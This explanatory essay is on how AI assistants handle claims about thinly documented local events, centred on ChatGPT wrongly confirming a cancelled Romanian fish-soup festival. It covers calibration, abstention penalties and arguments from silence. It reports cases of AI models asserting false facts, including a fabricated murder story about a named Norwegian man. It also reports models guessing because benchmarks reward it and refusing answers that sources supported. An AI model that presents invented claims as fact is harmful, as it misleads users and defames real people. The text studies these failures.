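# How language models should answer claims about local events with little online record

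## What makes a local event hard for an assistant to check

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies build assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT on these models, and people ask the assistants whether the council voted to close the swimming pool, whether there was a crash on the ring road last night, whether the police arrested a particular shopkeeper, or whether the festival is on this year. Each of these questions contains a local event claim, which is a statement that something happened or will happen in a particular town, district or region. An assistant can draw on thousands of pages about a national election, but it may find only one short notice, a misleading page or nothing about a village fair. An event has a thin record when a search turns up few or no documents about it, whether or not the event took place.

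### Jurilovca, September 2026

Jurilovca is a commune in Tulcea county, at the edge of Romania's Danube Delta. Its Festivalul Borșului Lipovenesc celebrates the fish soup of the Lipovans, a minority of Russian descent. On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches and many private cars brought visitors for the festival, but the town hall, which runs it, had not organised it. *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI* (Sîrbu, 2026), a report for the regional public radio station, put the number of visitors in the hundreds and quoted at length from a Facebook post by the mayor, Eugen Ion. When the town hall asked people where they got their information, some said they had seen it on social media. Others had asked ChatGPT whether the festival was on, and it had said yes. The town hall then asked ChatGPT itself and was also told that the festival was on that weekend, 4–5 September.

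The story of the nonexistent festival in Jurilovca is easy to exaggerate. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) reports ten to fifteen coaches. At about fifty seats each, that makes 500 to 750 people, plus those who drove, which fits the "hundreds" in most Romanian reports. Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026) says thousands, as does the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated" and blames "other AI systems" besides ChatGPT without naming one. ChatGPT was also only one cause of the turnout. Travel agencies had sold the excursions, and according to Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026), the false claim spread on social media before ChatGPT confirmed it, so many visitors were using the assistant to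 check something they had already heard.

A careful person searching online in late August could have found mostly material about past editions. The festival began in 2009 as a local party for 200 people, and in 2023 the cooks made 50,000 portions in 55 cauldrons, according to *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026), in the Budapest daily Népszava. An event of that size leaves plenty of photographs, menus and programmes behind.

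From the start of the summer, agencies also circulated posters for trips to the festival, some for late August, others for early or mid-September. *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival* (Brumă, 2026) reproduces the part of the mayor's post about these offers. According to the post, none of the agencies had telephoned the town hall. When the town hall found the offers and objected, some agencies apologised and others quietly dropped the trip, but a few insisted that the festival was on because they had seen it on the internet. Comparing the posters would have revealed a problem, since at most one of the three dates could be right.

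There was very little evidence against all this. *In Danube Delta, tourism meets debate*, a June 2026 feature on the tourist season by the national news agency Agerpres, reported in one sentence that Jurilovca had suspended the festival the year before for lack of money. The feature is mainly about other villages and the war across the border, and it gives no information about a 2026 edition. A search might also have turned up a different, real event. *Chef Scărlătescu vine în Deltă la Sărbătoarea Borșului de Pește din Crișan* (Țăndăreanu, 2026) announced a fish-soup festival for 28–29 August at Crișan, another Delta commune.

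It is unclear whether the town hall ever announced that there would be no festival. Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026) reports that the local administration did, but it also quotes the mayor's post: "we did NOT announce the festival, so it is NOT being held". Sîrbu adds that people who followed the commune's official pages knew there would be no festival. Quite possibly, no document outside those pages plainly stated before the coaches arrived that the 2026 festival was off.

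The source of ChatGPT's answer is just as uncertain. Știrile ProTV's *Cum au fost atrași sute de turiști la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026) reported as fact that the AI took the claim from the agencies' websites, but offered no evidence. Europa FM reported that ChatGPT had given the dates of the 2025 edition. That is hard to reconcile with the festival's suspension in 2025, which Agerpres and Adevărul both reported, and 4–5 September 2025 was a Thursday and Friday, odd days for a festival. ChatGPT may instead have extrapolated from the festival's fourteen-year run. The mayor's remarks, as quoted by Sîrbu, don't specify the version of ChatGPT or indicate whether it had searched the web.

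### Four situations behind the same question

Someone who asks whether a festival is on, or whether it happened, may be in any of four situations, and the online record differs in each.

A local event may be real but leave little online record. The only traces of a parish harvest supper might be a notice on the church door and three photographs in a private group. A web search would then find nothing, even though sixty people could confirm that the supper took place.

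The claim may be false. Someone may have invented the event as a joke, a fraud or a test of whether the assistant would play along, or may have misremembered the town. The main difficulty is that a search usually returns nothing for an invented parish supper, and can also return nothing for a real one. To tell them apart, an assistant needs other information, such as a sense of how much a parish of that size normally puts online.

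A cancelled or changed event can have a rich online record that still misleads, as in the Jurilovca case. Organisers have more reason to publicise a festival than to announce that it isn't happening, and pages from earlier years stay online. Similarly, when a later meeting reverses a council vote, or an arrest ends in release without charge, the first report often spreads more widely than the correction. An assistant that counts pages will tend to conclude that the event happened as originally planned.

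Finally, the event may be too recent to have an online record. An hour after a crash, for example, the police may not have issued a statement, and the local paper may not publish until morning. The best available answer will change once those reports appear, even though the facts of the crash will be the same. Until then, someone asking from the roadside may know more about the crash than an assistant can find online.

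The wording of a question often makes a local event harder to check. A visitor who asks what time the Jurilovca festival starts presupposes that the festival is on. An assistant that looks for a start time has accepted this presupposition without considering whether it is true.

### What the assistant can reply

An assistant can reply in five main ways, which it can combine. Abstention, the third in the table, means declining to give a verdict. It differs from denial because "I cannot confirm this" leaves open the possibility that the event took place.

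| Reply | What it might have been for Jurilovca | Harm when it is the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Yes, the festival is on 4–5 September. | People travel, pay or pass the claim on. If the claim is about an arrest, an innocent person acquires a criminal reputation. |
| Deny | No, there is no festival this year. | People miss a real event, ignore a real warning or disbelieve an honest witness. |
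| Abstain | I cannot confirm whether the festival is taking place. | The user loses an answer that the evidence would have supported, and may turn to something worse, such as an agency's poster. |
| Estimate | Probably not; perhaps one chance in five. | A number with nothing behind it passes for a measurement. |
| Report who says what | Agencies advertise three different dates. Agerpres reported a suspension in 2025. I find no announcement from the town hall. | The assistant misattributes a statement, leaves out the source that matters, or puts an advertisement on a level with the organiser. |

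A flat denial would have been correct in the Jurilovca case, but an assistant that denied every poorly documented event would wrongly deny the harvest supper.

False confirmations are also easier to notice than false denials. After ChatGPT wrongly confirmed a festival in Jurilovca, a line of coaches arrived in the small commune on a Saturday morning, where the mayor and the national press were almost certain to notice them. If it had wrongly told the same people that a real festival was off, they would have stayed at home in their separate towns, and most would never have learned of the mistake. News stories are therefore a poor sample of assistants' errors, and the Jurilovca case doesn't show that assistants wrongly confirm events more often than they wrongly deny them.

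The harm an error does depends on the claim. Știrile ProTV reported that the disappointed visitors filled the café terraces and took boat trips, and that a guesthouse owner was delighted with the unexpected trade. The same mistake about a contaminated water supply or a named person's arrest could do much more harm.

### How an assistant arrives at an answer

An assistant can answer from what the model learned in training, from a web search, or from both at once.

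Developers first train a language model to predict each next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. After each round of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve later predictions. Further training on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies turns the model into an assistant. The finished model does not include a library of its training documents, so it cannot look up what a document said or check whether it existed. When asked about Jurilovca, it composes a closed-book answer, using only the weights and the words of the question. Such answers tend to be reliable for facts that many documents repeat, and much less so for facts that only a few mention.

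The training cutoff is the date when the developer stops collecting text for a model. Suppose a model's cutoff is January 2026 and somebody asks it in September about that month's festival. Its training text covers years of past editions, and perhaps includes a line or two about the suspension in 2025, but it has none of the summer's posters and no Agerpres feature from June. If the model has to produce a date anyway, the likeliest continuation of that text is a festival around the usual time of year. Coverage is also thin for the months just before a cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens and the later pages are never collected. For anything after the cutoff, the lack of a report in the training text is not evidence about whether the event happened, since the text could not have included one.

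Web search is the usual remedy. The assistant first decides whether the question calls for a search. If so, it writes a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages with short extracts. The assistant may open some of them. The software then places the text of those pages alongside the user's question, and the model uses both to write its reply. Many assistants search again with a new query if the first results are poor.

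An assistant can go wrong at each step of checking a local event. A model that assumes the festival happens every year may not search. A query with the festival's Romanian name can miss an article that calls it the "Fish Borscht Festival". The mayor communicates through Facebook, much of which search tools cannot read. The pages that a search does return may mislead, as the agencies' offers did. Even if the assistant finds the right article, the Agerpres sentence concerns 2025. To conclude "probably not this year", the assistant has to combine last year's lack of money, the missing announcement and the disagreement among the posters.

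A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The answer about 4–5 September was false, so it counts as one however the model arrived at it. An unsupported statement counts even if it turns out to be true, as when a model with no information about the harvest supper asserts that it took place and happens to be right. The cause still matters a lot to developers, because a model that copied a bad advertisement needs better judgement about sources, while one that made up the date needs to recognise when it lacks information.

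### Measuring stated confidence

If an assistant expresses degrees of doubt, someone has to check that they are accurate. This takes many answers. If an assistant gives a festival an 80% chance of taking place and it doesn't, the estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, because that should happen one time in five. Researchers use two main measures for this check.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of all the answers an assistant gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Take an assistant that answers ten questions about local events. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers, and three of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other five, and two are right. In the 90% group the accuracy is 60%, a gap of 30 percentage points. In the 60% group the accuracy is 40%, a gap of 20 points. Expected calibration error, or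 ECE, is the average of these gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = (5/10 × 0.30) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.25

A perfect score is 0. This assistant is overconfident by 25 points on average.

The second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), ignores whether the percentages are accurate. It measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The assistant gave five right answers and five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 9 pairs the right answer has the higher confidence (three right answers at 90%, each against three wrong ones at 60%). In 4 pairs it has the lower. The remaining 12 are ties, and a tie counts as half:

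AUROC = (9 + 12/2) / 25 = 0.60

A score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. So this assistant's confidence is only slightly useful for deciding which answers to trust.

An assistant can score perfectly on one of the two measures and badly on the other. If the assistant had stated 50% confidence in all ten answers, five of which were right, its ECE would be a perfect 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its stated confidence wouldn't help anyone decide whether to drive to Jurilovca. If it had instead stated 90% on each of the five right answers and 80% on each of the five wrong ones, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE would be a very poor 0.45. A user who had learned to disregard any answer below 85% would do very well with that assistant, but one who took "80%" at face value would be wrong every time.

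When an assistant abstains, the question usually drops out of both calculations. An assistant can therefore score well by answering only the easy questions, so the scores mean little without the answer rate, the share of questions to which it gives a substantive answer.

### Three views of the right answer

None of these measures settles what ChatGPT should have told someone who asked about Jurilovca in the first week of September. There are three main views. The first is that an assistant should give a verdict only when a source supports it, and should otherwise say that it cannot confirm the claim. The second is that a missing report is itself evidence, and that its weight depends on how likely such an event was to be reported, much as the mayor reasoned that a festival of that size could not have gone unannounced. The third is that the assistant should report what each source says, with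 its date and standing, and leave the verdict to the person who asked.

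## The view that the assistant should give no verdict without a source

On this view, ChatGPT should have said that it could not confirm the Jurilovca festival, unless it had found an announcement from the town hall or a report based on one. The first argument for making this the default is that most of the tests developers use to grade language models reward giving a verdict without a source.

### Why models guess

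If an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student has no reason to leave a blank, because even a wild guess might earn the point. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers almost always test language models this way. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest admission of ignorance could still rank below a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers choose training methods and finished models partly by such scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess. A model that knows nothing about a town can still answer yes or no at random when asked whether a local festival is on, and on such questions it will earn half the marks on average.

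Even when a model can search the web, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Searches will often fail in this way when an event has little online record.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

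Guesses are especially likely to be wrong about one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that after the first stage of training a model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from a statistical estimate by Alan Turing. When many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has no pattern from which to work out the missing facts. Town meeting notes are one of the paper's examples of a source full of such facts. The result applies better to a council vote or an arrest than to the Jurilovca festival, which follows a pattern because it recurs every September. A finished assistant can still avoid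 hallucinating by saying that it doesn't know.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Each question includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The formula follows from asking when a guess breaks even. Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right and that an error costs L points. The average score from answering is then

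p − (1 − p) × L

which is above 0, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To put the break-even point at a chosen threshold t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L, which gives L = t/(1 − t).

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, a correct answer gains 1, and abstaining scores 0. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2; the 2026 version has 3.) A model that is 60% sure the festival is on should abstain, because saying it is on would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. At 80% it should answer, because the average score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

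| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −39.00 | −19.00 | −4.00 |

Even the smallest penalty reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. If one point is deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2.

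In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested the stated penalties on four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models mostly abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative average scores, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard: they asked each question twice and withheld the answer if the two replies disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Under ordinary grading it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which gives a developer who competes on accuracy a reason to leave it out.

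### From confidence to sources

A confidence threshold does not by itself require a source. In principle, a model could be 95% sure of an answer from memory alone, and the penalty would then favour giving that answer at every threshold up to 0.9. The demand for a source comes from the four models' overconfidence. If a model overrates its own answers, its confidence is a poor guide to whether it has passed the threshold, and a document that someone can open and read is a better one.

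Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, takes the stricter position. The paper argues that the fault lies in presenting text the model composed from learned patterns as though evidence supported it, and that the main control should be abstention, which stops such text before it reaches the user. In a small experiment, Hintsanen gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, some with a usable source text and others with an empty, irrelevant or contradictory one. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut the share of hallucinated answers from 38% to 0 for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to 0 for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

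Kalai and colleagues argue that attaching an honest, low confidence to a guess doesn't prevent the guess from being false. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet everything it asserts is false. They would sometimes prefer the model to withhold such answers, especially from people who disregard low-confidence warnings. How many people do so is a question for later, but the argument only requires that some do.

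### The verdict of "not enough evidence"

Fact-checking has a separate verdict for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. In FEVER, a dataset of claims that researchers built from Wikipedia in 2018, the label is "not enough info". AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset built from the published work of fact-checking organisations, uses "not enough evidence" and has another label for conflicting evidence. Like an abstention, a verdict of "not enough evidence" leaves open whether the event took place.

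Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show the importance of separating this verdict from "false". They had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model split articles into single claims, up to ten per article, and compared each claim with evidence retrieved separately using only the name of the article's subject. It labelled a claim "supported" if the evidence backed it, "refuted" if the evidence contradicted it, and "insufficient" if the evidence did neither, however doubtful the claim looked.

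On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and had too little information to settle 30.5%. A checker who counted the unsettled claims as refuted would have reported that nearly a third of all the claims were false, while one who dropped them would have reported that about 98% were true. Both would have left out the main finding, that Wikipedia could not settle three claims in ten.

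The distinction is hard to apply. A person rechecked 99 of the second model's verdicts against Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and judged only 24 of the claims to be refuted and 38 to have insufficient evidence. At least nine of the model's 33 refutations were therefore wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model can label a claim as refuted when nothing contradicts it, even if the correct label is available.

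### How OpenAI ranks the possible answers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The first edition, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, summarize the ranking in the December 2025 edition as right answer, then no answer, then wrong answer. They call that ranking vague.

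OpenAI has since changed the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the premise of a question about when the Jurilovca festival starts. According to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), in October it reorganised the guidance around five values, including "honesty and transparency", and adjusted some default behaviour. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted up to the end of 2025, but weaker evidence of what it wants now.

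The ranking only partly supports the abstaining view. Silence ranks above any wrong answer, hedged or not, but below a hedged right answer. An assistant that doesn't know whether its hedged answer is right can't tell from the order alone whether to give it. It also needs to know how much worse a wrong answer is than none, and this varies from one claim to another.

### Why the threshold should rise with the stakes

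Suppose a right verdict does the user b units of good, a wrong one does h units of harm, and abstaining does neither. Answering is then worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds h/(b + h). This is the same threshold as before, with the penalty L equal to h/b. If a wasted trip to a festival does three times as much harm as a successful trip does good, the assistant needs to be more than 75% sure. If a false report of an arrest does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, it needs to be more than 99% sure.

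When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it made up a story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on Holmen's behalf, citing the European rule that personal data must be accurate. noyb pointed out that the story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved by adding web search. noyb accepted that the newer version no longer told the story, but objected that the false data might still be in the model.

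Few cases favour abstention more than Holmen's. Nobody had asked about a murder, so the user would have lost nothing if the answer had left the murders out. The true details made the answer more dangerous, because an acquaintance who recognised the town and the children would have had some reason to believe the rest. An assistant therefore has to apply its threshold to each claim separately, not to the whole answer. Saying nothing is better than hedging when an accusation against a named person has no source. OpenAI lists damaging falsehoods about a person among the errors it wants to reduce, and expressing uncertainty among the remedies, but "he may have killed two of his sons" would have done Holmen much the same harm as the flat statement.

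Setting the threshold is difficult in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A test can solve this by stating a threshold in the question, but people who ask about last night's crash don't state one, so the assistant has to infer the stakes from what they ask.

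One wrong verdict can also do more harm than the other. If someone asks whether the council has declared the tap water unsafe, a false "yes" might lead them to buy a few bottles of water they don't need, while a false "no" could make a family ill. The assistant should therefore require much more evidence to answer "no" than to answer "yes".

### What blanket abstention costs

Abstaining can also do harm, as in the water example, where a family told "I cannot confirm that" may go on drinking the water. If abstaining does harm c, the threshold for answering falls from h/(b + h) to (h − c)/(b + h). With b = 1 and h = 3, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 75% sure if abstaining does no harm, but the threshold drops to 50% if c = 1. The penalty scheme always scores abstaining as 0, which suits an exam better than a question about an evacuation order.

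OpenAI evidently also sees a drawback in withholding answers. In March 2026 it advertised its GPT-5.3 Instant update partly as a way to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. In Hintsanen's experiment, ten of the fifty questions had a sufficient source text. Under the instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined to answer one of those ten. Ten questions are far too few to estimate a rate, but the refusals show that such an instruction can suppress a supported answer.

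This rule does the most harm in poorly documented places. Suppose an assistant confirms an event only when it finds a report, and it can find reports of 90% of public events in a city but only 10% in a rural district. The difference would appear in its answer rate but not in a count of its errors, since it may never make a false statement about either place. People in the district would also learn little when the assistant abstains, because it would abstain on every invented event and on nine out of ten real ones. Saeed and Razniewski note that Wikipedia under-represents the Global South, so a rule that relies on it as the source would leave more claims about those countries unsettled, whether or not they are true.

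Defenders of the view can reply that guessing would not help the district, because the model abstains most on the places it has read least about, and its guesses there would be the least reliable. A false accusation can also be harder to live down in a village than in a city. They can add that the remedy for a missing record is to find or create one. An assistant can abstain and still suggest asking the parish office or the town hall, and in Jurilovca a telephone call there would have settled the matter.

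This is a good reply to anyone who wants the assistant to guess, but it is less convincing where the assistant has evidence other than a report of the event itself. If a market has taken place every Saturday for thirty years, it very probably took place last Saturday, and a resident who asks is better off being told that. A strict rule requiring a source on last Saturday's market would forbid that answer, though a confidence threshold would allow it. The rule would also stop the assistant from denying an event so large that the lack of news coverage is evidence against it, which is the case the second view starts from.

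Having a source also doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. Hintsanen also tested an automatic filter that blocked answers based on a single score, which combined whether the model's repeated attempts disagreed, whether rewording the question changed the answer, and how few of the answer's words came from the supplied text. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to choose one and repeat it consistently, and they still gave a verdict on 70% of those questions when they should have abstained. An assistant that had found a travel agency's poster for Jurilovca could have passed the same filter. Defenders of the rule can require a better source, such as the organiser or a reporter who spoke to the organiser, and can treat conflicting sources as grounds for abstaining. The assistant would then have to judge the standing of each source, which is much harder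 than checking that it has one.

A last objection is that "I can't confirm that" may be taken to mean more than it says. When a friend says it, the listener often infers that the friend has looked into the claim and doubts it. A woman who mentions last week's harvest supper and gets this reply from the assistant may feel that she has been called a liar. If the claim is a rumour of an arrest, the phrase can instead keep the suspicion alive. Experiments would have to test whether readers do take it in these ways.

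Defenders reply that the problem is the stock wording, and that the assistant should explain what it means by giving no verdict: "I found no report either way, and suppers like this seldom get one." That is a much better answer to the woman. But to give it honestly, the assistant has to know how often such suppers are reported, and once it knows that, it has some evidence about whether this one took place.

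## The view that a missing report should count by how likely a report was

On this view, an assistant that searches for last week's harvest supper in a village and finds nothing should say that the supper may well have taken place, because parish suppers seldom reach the web. If it finds nothing about a gas explosion said to have killed three people in the same village, it should say that the explosion very probably did not happen, because the regional press, the fire service and the gas company would almost certainly have published something within the week.

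### The argument from silence

Historians call this an argument from silence: a source that should have mentioned an event doesn't, so the event probably didn't happen. People often dismiss such arguments with the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces to geologists of the 1890s. Henry Howorth had suggested that Danish pirates brought some of England's foreign boulders over as anchors, and asked where the ridge of debris was that a glacier should have left if it had carried them. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 with the saying, and credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Yet two years later Bell argued from absence too, writing that the sea could not have submerged the land because it would have left traces all over the country, and hardly any had turned up.

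Bell's two positions are consistent if the weight of a missing trace depends on how likely one was to find it. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this idea precise in 2009: a failed search is strong evidence of absence if the search was very likely to succeed, and weak evidence otherwise. The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly concluded that the textbook examples of this supposed fallacy are weak arguments but not unsound ones.

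The philosopher Timothy McGrew divides the chance that a historical source would mention an event into three probabilities: that the writer would have noticed the event, that the writer would then have recorded it, and that the record would have survived and reached today's historians. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* applies this analysis to a Victorian dispute. Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance of finding a mention if the event was real. Suppose a historian starts with a 50% chance that the event happened. If each probability is 0.9, the product is about 0.73, and silence raises the chance that the event never happened to 79%. If each is 0.67, the product is about 0.30, and silence raises that chance to only 59%.

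Arguments from silence weaken quickly when one source depends on another, as a Victorian dispute shows. In 1874 Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. J. B. Lightfoot pointed out that this silence had two stages. Papias would have had to notice the Gospels' standing, write about it and have the writing survive, and then Eusebius would have had to do the same with what Papias wrote. The probabilities of these six steps must be multiplied. Milstead calculates that if each is 0.95, the silence raises a historian's confidence in Cassels's conclusion from 50% to 79%, but if each is 0.6, it rises only to about 51%. Similarly, an assistant that relies on a newspaper's summaries of police statements will learn of a crash only if the police publish a statement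 and the newspaper picks it up.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People also use arguments from silence to judge claims about current events. The title of the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's 2011 essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, is the everyday form of the inference. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, gives the example of a woman in Manhattan who overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because the New York Times would have reported it. According to Goldberg, an inference like hers is reliable enough for knowledge when five conditions are met.

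| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail for a local event |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Some person or organisation tends to report such matters. | The town has no newspaper and the parish has no website. |
| Reliable coverage | The source dependably finds out about them and publishes them. | The newspaper covers council votes but not school fairs. |
| Sufficient interval | The source has had time to find out and publish. | The crash was an hour ago. |
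| Silence | The person has come across no report of the event. | A travel agency's poster says that the festival is on. |
| Receptivity | The person would come across a report if there were one. | The report is on Facebook, where the search tool cannot read it. |

A person can meet all five conditions by luck, so Goldberg counts the belief as justified only if the person is also sensitive to the institutions and habits that make the conditions likely to hold. The woman in Manhattan has a fair idea of how quickly news of a war spreads. An assistant would need a similar idea of how news travels in a particular town, and whether models have one is a question for a later section.

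News coverage supports this inference only for some subjects. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, gives the example of a video claiming that a standard estimate of global warming has shifted from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98 degrees. A viewer can't reject the claim just because the news didn't report it, since few editors would be interested in so small a revision. Levy isn't troubled by this limit, because the inference still protects the beliefs that public policy and ordinary decisions mainly rest on. It gives less protection to beliefs about local events, such as whether a school fair is on, because newspapers are unlikely to cover them even when they matter a lot to the people involved.

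### Turning silence into a probability

Goldberg's conditions say when silence is good enough for knowledge. An assistant that wants to give an estimate also needs to know what to believe when the conditions only partly hold, and for this it needs three quantities:

- p, the prior, is the chance that the event happened, judged before the search.
- r, the reporting probability, is the chance that an event of this kind and place, if it happened, left a report online.
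- s is the chance that the search finds a report if one exists.

If 1,000 claims each have a 70% prior, perhaps because a usually reliable neighbour passed them on, about 700 of the events happened and 300 didn't. If r, the chance that a real event was reported, is 0.95 and the search never misses a report, it finds reports of 665 real events. It returns nothing for the other 35 or, assuming that nobody has published a false report, for the 300 events that didn't happen. Only 35 of the 335 empty searches concern real events, so an empty search lowers the chance that the event happened from 70% to about 10%.

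The same steps give the general formula. A real event escapes the search with probability 1 − rs, and an event that didn't happen always does. The chance that the event happened, given an empty search, is therefore

p(1 − rs) / [p(1 − rs) + (1 − p)]

The table keeps the prior at 70% and varies the other two quantities. The values of r and s are illustrations, not measurements.

| Claim and search | r | s | Chance that it happened, after an empty search |
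|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal explosion a week ago, thorough search | 0.95 | 1 | 10% |
| Fatal explosion yesterday, thorough search | 0.8 | 1 | 32% |
| Fatal explosion an hour ago, thorough search | 0.2 | 1 | 65% |
| School fair last week, thorough search | 0.2 | 1 | 65% |
| Fatal explosion a week ago, poor search | 0.95 | 0.3 | 63% |
| Any event after the training cutoff, no search | any | 0 | 70% |
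| Any event certain to be reported and found | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A thorough search for the school fair and a poor search for the explosion lead to almost the same estimate, but the assistant should do different things next. It should search again for the explosion, perhaps in the local language or on the fire service's own site, because a report very probably exists if the event was real. More searching won't help with the fair, because even a perfect search leaves the estimate at 65%. The only way to improve that estimate is to ask somebody at the school.

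The last row describes an assistant that treats every empty search as a refutation, as though rs were always 1. That would be true only if every real event left a report and every search found it. Over-closure is concluding that something did not happen from a record too incomplete to show it. The rule that silence never refutes a claim amounts to assuming that rs is always 0.

A search may also turn up a false report of an event that never happened. If the chance of this is f, the term (1 − p) in the denominator becomes (1 − p)(1 − f). An empty search then counts for less against the claim, because an invented event is less likely to produce one. With r at 0.95, a perfect search and f at 0.5, the estimate for the explosion falls only to 19%. If false reports of invented events are as easy to find as true reports of real ones, an empty search is not evidence either way. Even good newsrooms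 sometimes publish false reports. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention that Der Spiegel put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, almost six years before he died.

A search about the festival in Jurilovca would have found the agencies' posters but no announcement from the town hall, and that was the absence that mattered. Suppose that after the suspension in 2025 the festival had an even chance of returning, and that the town hall would have announced its return with probability 0.9. Someone who followed the commune's official pages, and was certain to see any announcement, could have put the chance of a festival at 9% after seeing none. An assistant that could read little of Facebook, and had a 0.3 chance of finding an announcement if there was one, should have put it at 42%, because its failure to find one was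 weaker evidence against a festival.

Whether an estimate justifies a verdict depends on the thresholds in the previous section. An assistant that thinks there is a 10% chance the explosion happened is 90% sure that it didn't, which is enough to deny it if the required confidence is 75% but not if it is 95%. Even below the threshold, "very probably not" gives a worried relative more information than "I cannot confirm that".

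Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for something close to this in its constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude should hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, acknowledge when it is unsure or doesn't know, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. An assistant that thinks there is a 10% chance that an explosion happened, but says only that it cannot confirm one, conveys less confidence than it has. The constitution doesn't require percentages, so a phrase such as "very probably not" would be enough.

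### How often events leave a report

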